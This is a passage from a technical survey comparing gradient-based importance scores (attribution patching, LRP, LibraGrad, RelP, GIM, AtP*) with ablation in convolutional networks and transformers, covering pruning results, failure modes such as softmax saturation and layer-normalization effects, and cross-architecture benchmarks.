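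*REACH* (2026), a study of networks that estimate radio conditions for vehicles, does the most to prevent cancellation. It ranks the 256 filters in each block by the absolute activation times the absolute gradient at every position. This score is high for channels that are active where the output is sensitive to them, but it overestimates the effect of removing a channel whose contributions offset each other.

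### Conductance compared with ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance, which measures how much of the change in output passes through each neuron as a black image turns into the actual one. They used 100 ImageNet photographs and an Inception network with 5,484 filters. For each photograph, they removed the ten filters with the highest conductance one at a time and recorded how far the logit of the predicted class fell. They repeated the test with the top filters from three other scores, and with a 256-filter convolutional network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the linear correlation between score and drop.

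| Score | Photographs | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that this test artificially favours gradient times activation. Removing one filter while the rest stay intact is much like taking a gradient with a large step, so the two should agree. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes Ablation-CAM, which uses the same similarity to replace the gradient with removal. To draw heat maps of the image regions behind a classification, it weights each channel by the measured drop in the class score when that channel is removed.

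The warning matters less for predicting the effect of single removals, where 0.92 is useful evidence. But the test removed only filters in a score's top ten, so it can't reveal important filters that the score ranked lower.

Conductance did better on another task, in which the researchers used each score to pick a few filters and trained a simple classifier on them to distinguish five classes. With five filters, accuracy averaged 68.9% for conductance and 56.9% for gradient times activation. With twenty, the figures were 87.8% and 84.4%. A filter can therefore be characteristic of a class even when removing it has little effect on the network.

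### Integrated scores and recent comparisons

The gradient at a network's current weights can miss a channel whose importance appears only as its weights shrink. Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022) observed this in *SInGE* when they gradually reduced the weights of single neurons to zero in ResNet-56, a CIFAR-10 classifier. For some neurons, the gradient was small at first but then rose sharply. Their score therefore multiplies the size of the weights by the size of the gradient at each stage and adds up the results. If the terms kept their signs and the steps were small enough, the sum would be roughly proportional to the effect of removal. Using sizes instead prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling.

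They compared the scores by pruning the network without retraining. The original accuracy was 93.5%, and guessing gives 10%.

| Score | 75% of weights removed | 85% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 42.4% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Gradient size | 77.7% | 28.3% | 10.0% |
| Weight size times gradient size | 92.4% | 90.3% | 10.0% |
| The same product, added up along the path | 93.2% | 92.8% | 85.4% |

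Up to 85%, the single-gradient product was almost as good as the integrated score. The difference became large only under extreme pruning.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full comparison, which ranks a convolutional network's channels by their effect on the predicted class, using both gradients and removal. In the closest study, *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) examined how channels in one layer affect a single neuron in the next. They identified the 50 image patches that activate the neuron most strongly, removed channels from the layer before it, and counted how many of those patches remained in the top 50.

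They compared this with integrated gradients, using zero as the reference and 50 steps. In ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, the correlation for single channels was above 0.6 in every layer tested and almost perfect in several layers of ResNet50. The correlation fell as they removed larger groups, up to 50 channels at a time, which is expected if channels interact. Because the target was only one layer away, these correlations may be higher than they would be for the final output.

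### Pruning by relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also scores every channel in one backward pass, but it does not use derivatives of the output. It starts with a relevance of 1 at the correct class and passes this amount back through the layers. In the version that Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, used for pruning, neuron $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^+}\,R_j$$

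where $a_i$ is its activation, $w_{ij}$ is its weight into neuron $j$ of the next layer, and the plus sign means that negative products count as zero. Each neuron thus divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores need no rescaling.

When Yeom and colleagues retrained VGG-16 after each round of pruning, LRP led the gradient score by only 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points on five datasets. With ResNet-50, the lead reached 6.7 points on one dataset. When they pruned without retraining, using ten images from each of three ImageNet classes, LRP's largest leads were 9.6 points for VGG-16, 61.8 for ResNet-18 and 51.8 for ResNet-50.

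One reason may be that the gradient score depends heavily on which examples it uses. In small test networks, two gradient rankings made from different examples shared only about half of their top 250 neurons, while two LRP rankings shared about 93%. A stable ranking isn't necessarily correct, though, since ranking by weight size gives the same order whichever examples are used. Yeom and colleagues measured accuracy after pruning but did not compare LRP scores with the effects of single removals. Their results therefore show that LRP chooses good sets of channels to delete, but not that it estimates each channel's effect.

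Malik, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability-Aware Pruning for Efficient Medical Image Analysis*, found a smaller advantage for LRP. They pruned three kinds of image classifier on four medical datasets. Removing 30% of neurons lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 points with LRP and by 2.6 to 3.9 points with integrated gradients, depending on how they chose the examples for scoring. The differences between networks and datasets were larger than these.

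### Removal and performance after retraining

In all these comparisons, removal is the standard that a score requiring less computation should match. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, asked whether that standard is useful when engineers retrain the network after pruning, as they usually do. For each of several networks, they chose many random sets of channels to delete, typically half of those in each layer. For each set, they measured the training loss right after deletion, then retrained the network and measured its test accuracy. In total they trained about 37,000 models.

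The Kendall correlation compares how many pairs two measures put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders. If low loss after deletion predicted high final accuracy, the correlation between them would be close to −1. It was 0.02 for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, 0.01 for VGG19 on CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and 0.19 for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. In VGG19, the set whose deletion gave the lowest loss led to lower final accuracy than 71% of the random sets.

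The relationship did hold in a tiny classifier of handwritten digits, where Feng and colleagues could test every combination. When they deleted 20% of one layer, the correlations were between −0.60 and −0.76. Deleting half of all three convolutional layers weakened the correlation to −0.14. The correlation also weakened with harder images and with wider or deeper networks.

Feng and colleagues also tested the first-order gradient score on ResNet-50. Final accuracy had a correlation of 0.046 with the total score of the deleted channels and −0.006 with their total weight size. They treat the second result as consistent with the idea behind pruning by weight size, but neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Accuracy after a tenth of the retraining predicted final accuracy well.

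The study's design probably makes removal look less useful than it is. Deleting a random half of every layer can destroy a network, and it is then hard to tell from the loss which channels mattered. In the study's one vision transformer, the loss after deletion was between 6.98 and 7.07 for all ten sets, slightly worse than the 6.91 from guessing evenly among 1,000 classes. A careful ranking might find sets with a much lower loss than any in a random sample. In the 2019 study, where Molchanov and colleagues deleted a few channels at a time and trained in between, choosing channels at random or by weight size gave the worst results on ResNet-20. But Feng and colleagues found no useful correlation even when they pruned ResNet-50 in five rounds with retraining after each.

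If the result holds, it undermines removal as a criterion for pruning when the network is then retrained. Retraining changes all the remaining weights, so a removal score measured on the original network may not predict how well the retrained one will perform. The result does not affect claims about the original network, such as the claim that deleting a channel lowers a logit by 2 on a particular photograph. Feng and colleagues note that criteria based on removal still work well when no retraining follows.

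The two questions also depend on different properties of a channel. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) distinguishes how much a channel contributes to the task from how easily other channels in its layer could replace it. Channels that contribute similar amounts can differ in how replaceable they are. In one layer of a ResNet-18, about 26% of the channels selected by a single score were not selected when the researchers considered both properties.

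## Transformers: where gradient scores fail

A gradient score can fail completely in a transformer, although in convolutional networks one computed at the right place ranks channels in nearly the same order as removal does. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared attribution patching with activation patching on the John-and-Mary task. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.979 for the attention blocks of GPT-2 small but 0.006 for the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large.

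Several known causes of gradient score failures in transformers are operations that the classic convolutional networks lacked: the attention softmax, layer normalization and the multiplication of two computed quantities. Gradient scores can also fail because a component can affect the output through many routes, and these effects can cancel.

### Flat regions of the softmax

Suppose an attention head can read from two positions, and the first position's score before the softmax is 8 higher than the second's. The softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.9997. If a patch lowers the gap by 10, to −2, that weight falls to 0.12, a drop of about 0.88. But the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.003, because it multiplies the change of 10 by the softmax's slope at the starting point, which is the product of the two weights, about 0.0003.

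The estimate is much better in the opposite direction. At a gap of −2 the slope is 0.105, so the estimated increase in the weight from raising the gap by 10 is 1.05, and the true increase is 0.88. Attribution patching can therefore miss a query or key with the clean run's gradient but find it with the corrupted run's.

The softmax can also be flat when no single position dominates. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the gradient with respect to a raw score as

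$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial u_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

where $u_j$ is the raw score for position $j$, $s_j$ is its weight, and $g_j$ is the derivative of the metric $m$ with respect to that weight. If all positions with sizeable weights affect the metric equally, the differences $g_j - g_k$ are zero and the gradient nearly vanishes.

For example, suppose three positions have raw scores of 0, 0 and −6, and the metric is the total weight on the first two. Lowering the first score moves attention to the second position, which contributes just as much, so the gradient for each of these two scores is only 0.0006. Suppressing both scores moves all the attention to the third position and lowers the metric from almost 1 to 0. The first two positions are redundant within a single head, so suppressing one score at a time also misses their effect.

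Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and found it in every input they tested. The average number of cases per input ranged from 65 to 1,200, depending on the model and dataset. They counted a case when a head had one of the most influential 1% of attention weights and its $g_j$ values varied by less than 10% across the positions with weights above 0.01. In these cases, suppressing the two largest scores together consistently had more effect than the sum of the effects of suppressing each alone.

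### Layer normalization

Layer normalization divides a vector by a measure of its size, so doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged. A component that makes up most of the vector can therefore shrink slightly with almost no effect on the result, and a gradient measures the effect of this kind of small change.

A simplified version of normalization, which divides a two-entry vector by its length, shows how large the error can be. Suppose one component supplies the first entry, 3, and all the others together supply the second, 0.3. The metric is the first entry after division, 0.995. Gradient times activation gives the large component a score of only 0.01, but removing that component lowers the metric to 0.

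The other components score −0.01 in this example, so the scores add up to zero. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves the general result for full layer normalization, that the total approaches zero as $\varepsilon$, the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, gets smaller. Single components can still have large positive or negative scores, but together those scores account for none of the output.

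Integrated gradients often has the same problem in practice when the reference is zero, although it should avoid it in theory. As the vector grows from zero, its direction doesn't change, so the normalized result is almost the same at every step. Nearly all the change happens at the start, where the vector is as small as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Mehri and colleagues prove that, with any fixed number of steps, the computed score for a normalization layer also approaches zero.

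In tests on seven image transformers, the sum of the integrated-gradients scores, computed with 50 steps, missed the change in the logit by an average of 6.2. Exact integration would have reduced this error to zero. When the scores were instead the input multiplied by a single gradient, their sum missed the logit by 8.3. The problem is less severe with a contrasting prompt as the reference, because the two states then usually point in different directions.

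### Products counted twice

Transformers multiply pairs of computed quantities: queries by keys, attention weights by values and, in many newer models, the outputs of two branches inside each MLP block. If a component feeds both branches, the gradient counts its effect once through each.

Edin and colleagues give an example with single numbers. An input of 3 produces a query of $3\times4=12$ and a key of $3\times5=15$, so their product is 180. Setting the input to zero reduces the product to zero, so the input's true effect is 180. The gradient with respect to the input is $4\times15 + 5\times12 = 120$, and multiplying it by the input gives an estimate of 360, twice the true effect. If the output passes through a second product of the same kind, the estimate is four times the true effect.

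The gradient score is correct for a component that feeds only one branch. Setting the query to zero removes 180, and the query multiplied by its gradient is also $12\times15=180$. The error therefore depends on how a component's output divides between the branches, so it can change the ranking of components as well as the size of their scores.

### Effects that cancel

A component affects the logits directly and also through each later block that reads its output. When later blocks compensate for the component, the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and partly cancel. A small error in estimating one of them can then be large relative to the total effect.

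Suppose a component's direct effect is $+1.0$ and its indirect effect is $-0.8$, for a total of $0.2$. If curvature in the later blocks causes the gradient method to estimate the indirect effect as $-0.99$, the estimated total is $0.01$. A 24% error in the indirect effect has reduced the score to a twentieth of its true value, so the component drops far down the ranking even though the estimates of both effects are roughly correct.

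### The argument from completeness

Mehri and colleagues argue that normalization, attention, products and smooth activation functions all break a property of classic convolutional networks, and that this property explains why gradient scores worked well there. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so near almost any input it computes exactly $Wx + b$, and its gradient with respect to the input is $W$. If the constants inside the network also receive scores, all the scores add up to the output:

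$$f(x) = \nabla_x f\cdot x + \sum_i \nabla_{b_i} f\cdot b_i$$

Here the $b_i$ are constants such as biases. This is a stricter form of completeness than integrated gradients has, because it needs only one gradient. Filters, pooling, ReLUs, frozen batch normalization and skip connections all have this property, and so does any network made from them.

Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions makes the failures easier to compare. If multiplying an operation's inputs by $t$ multiplies its output by $t^k$, then gradient times input, summed over the inputs, equals $k$ times the output. The total is correct for a linear operation or a ReLU, where $k$ is 1. It is twice the output for a product of two branches, where $k$ is 2, and zero for layer normalization, where $k$ is 0. The GELU and the attention softmax have no fixed $k$, so their errors vary with the input.

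LibraGrad restores the property by changing only the backward pass, so the network's outputs stay the same. It treats attention weights, the denominators in layer normalization, and the factor $\Phi(x)$ in the GELU as constants. Where an MLP block multiplies two branches together, it halves the gradient through each. The scores of the inputs and constants then add up to the logit exactly.

Mehri and colleagues tested this on ViT-B, a transformer that classifies images by cutting them into patches. They deleted patches in order of score, highest first, and recorded how quickly the model stopped giving its original answer. The table lists 100 minus the average accuracy during deletion, so higher is better. Each figure is an average over four datasets of 1,000 images. FullGrad+ adds up gradient times activation at every layer, along with the scores of the constants.

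| Score for patches | Ordinary backward pass | With LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 26.9 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 36.6 | – |
| Input times gradient | 37.0 | 38.1 |
| FullGrad+ | 48.1 | 62.8 |

Integrated gradients did no better than input times gradient, despite using 50 gradients instead of one. It was slightly ahead on two datasets and behind on the other two. But on a different test, the drop in the true label's probability, integrated gradients led by 16.6 to 12.7. It also led on average across seven other image transformers, by 32.1 to 30.7. These experiments scored parts of the input, so they are only indirect evidence about heads and neurons.

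LibraGrad improved nearly every gradient method, but on a dataset of X-rays it lowered the result for input times gradient from 25.5 to 21.6. To find out which repairs mattered, Mehri and colleagues left them out in turn when computing FullGrad+ for EVA2-S, an image transformer whose MLP blocks multiply two branches.

| Repairs used | Deletion result |
|---|---|
| All | 71.7 |
| All except smooth activations | 71.6 |
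| All except products in MLP blocks | 67.0 |
| All except attention | 65.2 |
| All except attention and layer normalization | 61.2 |
| All except layer normalization | 49.9 |
| None | 48.0 |

The repair to layer normalization made the largest difference. Repairing only attention gave 49.9, which was worse than the 61.2 with neither repair. The errors from different operations can evidently offset each other, so correcting one of them doesn't always improve the scores.

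LibraGrad also improved the scores for MLP-Mixer, an image classifier that uses MLP blocks instead of attention to combine information from different patches. So attention can't be the only cause of poor gradient scores. MLP-Mixer still contains layer normalization and GELUs, and the EVA2-S results suggest that normalization is the more likely cause.

### AtP\*: correcting two kinds of false negative

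Kramár and colleagues traced many of attribution patching's false negatives in language models to flat regions of the softmax and to cancellation. Their improved method, AtP\*, adds a correction for each.

The query-key fix is the exact recalculation of attention weights mentioned earlier. To score a query, the method combines the query from the contrasting prompt with the clean keys and computes the new attention weights. It then multiplies the change in each weight by the gradient with respect to that weight:

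$$\hat{E}_{q} = \sum_k \left(s_k^{\text{patched}} - s_k\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial s_k}$$

In the example with a gap of 8, this formula uses the true change of −0.88 instead of −0.003.

Keys take more work because every later position can read from a key. Recomputing all the weights for each key in turn would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that changing one key leaves the other weights in the same proportions to each other. The new weight for that key therefore determines all the rest, and the time grows only with the square of the length, as in ordinary attention.

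GradDrop, the correction for cancellation, repeats the backward pass once for each layer. Each time, it sets the gradient through that layer's output to zero, which removes every route that passes through the layer. It then combines the resulting estimates:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat{E}^{(\ell)}\right|$$

$L$ is the number of layers, and $\hat{E}^{(\ell)}$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero.

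Suppose the model in the cancellation example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The combined score is $(1.0 + 10\times0.01)/11 = 0.1$. This is half the true effect of 0.2 but ten times the original estimate, which may be enough to keep the component near the top of the list. The method takes $L$ extra backward passes, or about half that if the program reuses intermediate results.

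Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation explained why plain attribution patching had badly underestimated neurons that GradDrop recovered. They looked at three such neurons in the language model Pythia-12B. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so other routes must have offset most of it. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its cancellation was presumably between routes through different later layers.

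### What AtP\* recovered in Pythia

Kramár and colleagues ran their main experiments on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads as one set of components and the neurons of MLP blocks as another, counting each component separately at each token position. They patched clean runs with activations from contrasting prompts and used the negative log probability of the correct next token as the metric.

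To compare methods, they imagined a researcher who works down an estimated ranking and confirms each component's effect by patching it. For many values of $K$, they counted the forward passes this researcher would need to find the $K$ components with the largest true effects. With a perfect ranking, the researcher would need exactly $K$ passes. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure heavily penalises a false negative, because the researcher must first check everything ranked above it.

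The other methods used no gradients. One patched components in random order. Another patched random sets and compared the average effect of sets with and without a given component. Others patched fixed blocks of components, then examined the individual components in the blocks with the largest effects. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than any of these, and the corrections usually improved it further where false negatives remained.

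The results differed by component type:

| Components | One pair of prompts | Average over many pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values and outputs of heads | The query-key fix removed most false negatives | The query-key fix still helped, but GradDrop added little |
| MLP neurons | GradDrop recovered the largest false negatives | Plain attribution patching was usually sufficient |

Plain attribution patching has the most trouble with queries and keys because they feed straight into the softmax. It made fewer serious errors on neurons, partly because Kramár and colleagues scored them after the activation function. Cancellation tends to depend on the exact prompts, so averaging over many prompt pairs reduces it even without GradDrop. The researchers tested this with 120 pairs of sentences about people's names and 100 pairs in which the next word was "a" or "an".

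Few false negatives remained. Kramár and colleagues needed noticeably less compute in Pythia-12B to find 90% of the top components than to find all of them. The methods were only somewhat less effective on two unrelated snippets of text, so their success doesn't depend on carefully matched prompts.

The results depended on the direction of patching. On the sentences about names, AtP\* ranked components notably less well when the researchers restored clean activations in a corrupted run, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this. They tested only the order of the components, not the size of the estimated effects. They expected worse estimates for whole layers, where patches are larger and the network is further from linear.

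The query-key fix corrects the score of a query or key, but it still uses the ordinary gradient through the softmax to estimate the effect of an earlier component that alters the query. If the attention is saturated, the method can find the query but miss the component that controls it.

### RelP and GIM: changing the backward pass

AtP\* keeps the ordinary gradient and adds further calculations. RelP and GIM, both from 2025, instead alter the gradient at troublesome operations, as LibraGrad does, and then multiply it by the difference between two activations, as in attribution patching. Both need only two forward passes and one backward pass.

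RelP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, which did well in pruning convolutional networks. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat the denominators in layer normalization and the factor $\Phi(x)$ in the GELU as constants. In models that multiply two branches inside an MLP block, they also halve the gradient through each branch. Linear operations and attention keep their ordinary gradients. A special rule for attention was available, but they did not use it in their experiments.

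RelP was tested on 100 pairs of prompts from the John-and-Mary task, with the two names swapped between the prompts in each pair. The table shows how closely attribution patching (AtP) and RelP each correlate with activation patching.

| Model | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | MLP, AtP | MLP, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
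| GPT-2 medium | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

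RelP was better than attribution patching in every comparison except the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. The largest gains were for MLP blocks and the residual stream. Estimates for attention outputs improved little in most models because attribution patching already estimated them well.

Some of the lowest correlations may reflect a few large errors rather than a poor ranking throughout, because this kind of correlation gives great weight to extreme values. The first MLP block of GPT-2 small is a likely source of such values. It works almost as an extension of the token vectors, has a large effect, and is hard to approximate with a straight line. RelP estimates its effect much more accurately.

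On Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the table, RelP's correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62. That is better than attribution patching but too low to rely on the ranking without checking it. All of these results come from a single task with very regular sentences.

GIM, short for Gradient Interaction Modifications, aims at a different quantity. Edin and colleagues want to estimate what happens when several interacting components change together, so that redundant components no longer seem unimportant. They make three changes to the backward pass:

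- **Softer attention.** GIM divides the raw attention scores by 2 and recomputes the softmax before taking its gradient. This spreads the weights more evenly.
- **Constant denominators.** It treats the size of the vector in layer normalization as fixed.
- **Halved products.** It halves the gradient where queries meet keys, where attention weights meet values, and where two branches meet in an MLP block.

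In the example with raw scores of 0, 0 and −6, softening the attention gives the third position more weight. The product of weights in the gradient formula then rises about twentyfold for each of the first two positions, from 0.0006 to 0.012, but is still far below the joint effect of almost 1. Edin and colleagues found this change by experiment. On Llama-3.2 1B, the gradient with softened attention estimated the effect of suppressing two scores together better than the ordinary gradient did.

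They also left out each change in turn when scoring input words. To test the scores, they replaced the highest-scored words first and measured the average relative drop in the output. For Gemma-2 2B answering yes-or-no questions, full GIM scored 0.59. It scored 0.53 without softer attention, 0.37 without constant denominators, and 0.09 without halved products, the same as the ordinary gradient.

As with LibraGrad, the changes did not always help. For Qwen-2.5 3B on a hate-speech dataset, leaving out the constant denominators raised the result from 0.63 to 0.81. In separate tests on three models, GIM did best in the early layers, while integrated gradients did slightly better in the middle and late ones. GIM also led one of the two rankings in a benchmark for finding circuits.

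The methods handle the same operations differently:

| Operation | AtP\* | LibraGrad | RelP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention softmax | Exact for queries and keys being scored | Constant weights | Ordinary gradient | Softer weights |
| Layer normalization | Ordinary gradient | Constant denominator | Constant denominator | Constant denominator |
| Smooth activation function | Ordinary gradient | Constant factor | Constant factor | Ordinary gradient |
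| Product of branches in an MLP block | Ordinary gradient | Halved | Halved | Halved |

### What constant attention weights hide

Treating attention weights as constants gives scores with a clean total, but it leaves out one of the main ways components influence each other. A head can matter because it determines where a later head attends. On the John-and-Mary task, the heads that steer GPT-2 small's name movers away from the repeated name do so by changing the name movers' queries, which changes their attention weights.

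If the backward pass treats those weights as constants, the gradient along this route is exactly zero. A steering head can still receive a score for information it passes on through the values, but not for the steering itself. Every query and key also scores zero. In the example with a gap of 8, the estimated change in attention falls from 0.003 to 0, while the true change is still 0.88.

Edin and colleagues raise this objection to earlier methods that hold attention weights constant, and GIM keeps a gradient through the softmax for that reason. RelP also keeps one, but it is the ordinary gradient, which stays small where attention is saturated. LibraGrad's deletion tests are unlikely to show the omission clearly, because an image patch supplies values as well as keys and can still score highly when its score leaves out the effect of its keys.

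### Completeness does not guarantee agreement with removal

Scores can add up exactly to the output and still be wrong for individual components. The saturated function $\min(a,1)+0.5b$ at $a=3$ and $b=1$ is piecewise linear, so it has completeness, the property that LibraGrad restores. A ReLU network can compute $\min(a,1)$ as $1-\max(0,1-a)$. The $\max$ term is flat at $a=3$, so $a$ scores 0 and the constant 1 gets all the credit for $\min(a,1)$. The scores add up to the correct total of 1.5, but removing $a$ lowers the output by 1. Classic convolutional networks therefore also have this weakness, and completeness can't be the whole reason that gradients work well in them.

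Halving the gradient scores at a product can even make them agree less with removal. If $a$ and $b$ both equal 1 and feed separate branches of the product $ab$, removal and the ordinary gradient both give each a score of 1. Halving gives each 0.5, so the scores correctly sum to the product's value of 1 but underestimate the effect of removing either component. Halving gives the right score for a component that feeds both branches equally. Most components fall between these two cases, and Edin and colleagues accept that dividing by 2 is too coarse for them.

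The constant-factor rule for the GELU has a similar limitation. It is exact when a neuron's input is set to zero, but it can be badly wrong when the input is patched from a contrasting prompt. If the input is 1, the GELU outputs 0.84, and setting the input to zero removes all of it. The rule also gives 0.84, while the ordinary gradient gives 1.08. If a patch changes the input from −2 to 2, the output rises by 2.0, but the rule predicts a rise of 0.09 and the ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 0.34.

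Whether to hold the normalization denominator constant also depends on the size of the patch. Kramár and colleagues worked this out for a model that only divides a vector by its length. If the patch turns the vector without changing its length, a constant denominator gives the exact answer. If the patch makes the vector 10% longer without turning it, the ordinary gradient is exact and the constant denominator gives an error of 10%. With some unusual exceptions, the constant denominator was better when the original and patched vectors were more than 60 degrees apart. It was often worse when they were closer.

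Patching a single head usually changes the residual stream's direction only slightly, while patching the whole stream can change it much more. This fits RelP's large gains for the residual stream and its small gains for attention outputs in most models. It doesn't explain the gains for MLP blocks, where RelP's other rules may matter more. Holding the normalization denominator constant also leaves out the part of compensation that comes from rescaling, so the score doesn't estimate the full effect of a removal.

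GIM deliberately does not aim to measure the effect of a single removal. With raw scores of 0, 0 and −6, suppressing one of the first two lowers the metric by about 0.001, and suppressing both lowers it by almost 1. Edin and colleagues say that the right target depends on whether the change under study would affect several interacting scores at once, and GIM assumes that it always does. The joint effect may be more useful for finding every part that supports a behaviour, but predicting the result of deleting one head requires the single-removal effect.

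## Do the methods behave differently across model types?

Gradient scores closely match the effects of removing components in several convolutional networks but fail badly in some transformers. The studies behind these results used different components, metrics and replacement values, so researchers have to apply the same methods to both kinds of model to find out whether architecture is responsible. Most studies that do this score pixels or image regions, which makes them only indirect evidence about rankings of channels, heads and layers, and the two largest reached opposite conclusions.

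### Thirteen methods on eight image classifiers

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) applied 13 methods to eight pretrained image classifiers, using the same 1,000 photographs for each. All the methods score pixels. One classifier, ResNet-50, is a convolutional network, and the other seven use attention. In ViT-B/16, every image patch can attend to every other patch. Swin-B limits attention to small windows, PVT-v2 reduces the number of keys and values, and MaxViT-S combines local blocks with a sparse grid across the whole image. MobileViT-v2 mixes convolutions with attention. EfficientViT-B1 and its larger version, B2, replace the attention softmax with a linear formula.

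The main comparison uses the Pointing Game, which records how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. The box covers 59% of the photograph on average, so a random pixel would score about 0.6. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the eleven methods that work on all eight models, separately for each model, and compared every pair of rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48). They concluded that rankings found on convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers.

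The 0.35 is weak support for that conclusion, because it averages 28 pairs of models and only seven include ResNet-50. In the published scores, the average correlation is 0.48 between ResNet-50 and the other seven models, but only about 0.31 among those seven. On average, a ranking found on ResNet-50 therefore carried over to attention-based models better than their own rankings did to one another. Nishankar and colleagues single out ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 as a weak pair, with a correlation of 0.17. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B1 is even lower, at about −0.15. The lowest, about −0.34, is between Swin-B and EfficientViT-B1, which both use attention.

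Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ cause much of the disagreement. Without them, the average correlation rises from 0.35 to about 0.60. To make a heat map from a late layer, Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient over the grid and adds up the results. Its Pointing Game score was 0.98 on ResNet-50 but 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, which is below chance.

Grad-CAM is especially relevant here because it weights internal channels to produce its heat map. But its failure on EfficientViT doesn't show that those weights were wrong. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure to linear attention, which gives every grid position information from the whole image. Activity in EfficientViT's last layer was much more even across the grid than in Swin-B's (coefficient of variation 0.29 versus 0.56). A channel can then greatly affect the output even though its activity no longer shows where the object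 is.

Grad-CAM++ has a different problem. It weights each position by a ratio of higher derivatives, and the denominator can come close to zero. Its score was 0.97 on ResNet-50 but only 0.49 on ViT-B/16, where Grad-CAM scored 0.93.

### Occlusion and gradients in the same study

Occlusion, integrated gradients and input times gradient are the pixel versions of the main component scores. The table gives their results on the Pointing Game, labelled "location", and on the Faithfulness Estimate. The Faithfulness Estimate is the correlation between the scores of groups of pixels and the drop in the output when each group is hidden, so it comes closer than the Pointing Game to testing whether a score predicts the effect of removal.

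| Model | Occlusion, location | Integrated gradients, location | Input times gradient, location | Occlusion, faithfulness | Integrated gradients, faithfulness | Input times gradient, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.160 | 0.035 | −0.001 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.079 | 0.016 | −0.083 |
| Swin-B | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.67 | −0.045 | 0.079 | 0.053 |
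| PVT-v2 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.008 | 0.213 | 0.138 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.153 | −0.056 | 0.086 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.014 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.234 | 0.076 | 0.002 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.057 | 0.028 | 0.073 |

On location, occlusion ranked first of the three methods on every model except EfficientViT-B2. Both gradient methods scored roughly at chance on ViT-B/16, Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S. But integrated gradients scored 0.90 on the other three attention-based models, almost as high as on ResNet-50, so attention alone doesn't make it fail. The lack of a softmax might explain the good results on the EfficientViT models, although input times gradient was still near chance on the larger one.

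A stricter location test measures the share of the total score that falls inside the object's exact outline. A random map would score 0.18. Input times gradient scored 0.44 on ResNet-50, between 0.29 and 0.35 on the four models where it had dropped to chance, and between 0.39 and 0.46 on the remaining three. The large box alone therefore does not explain the drop on those four models. This test did not include occlusion or integrated gradients.

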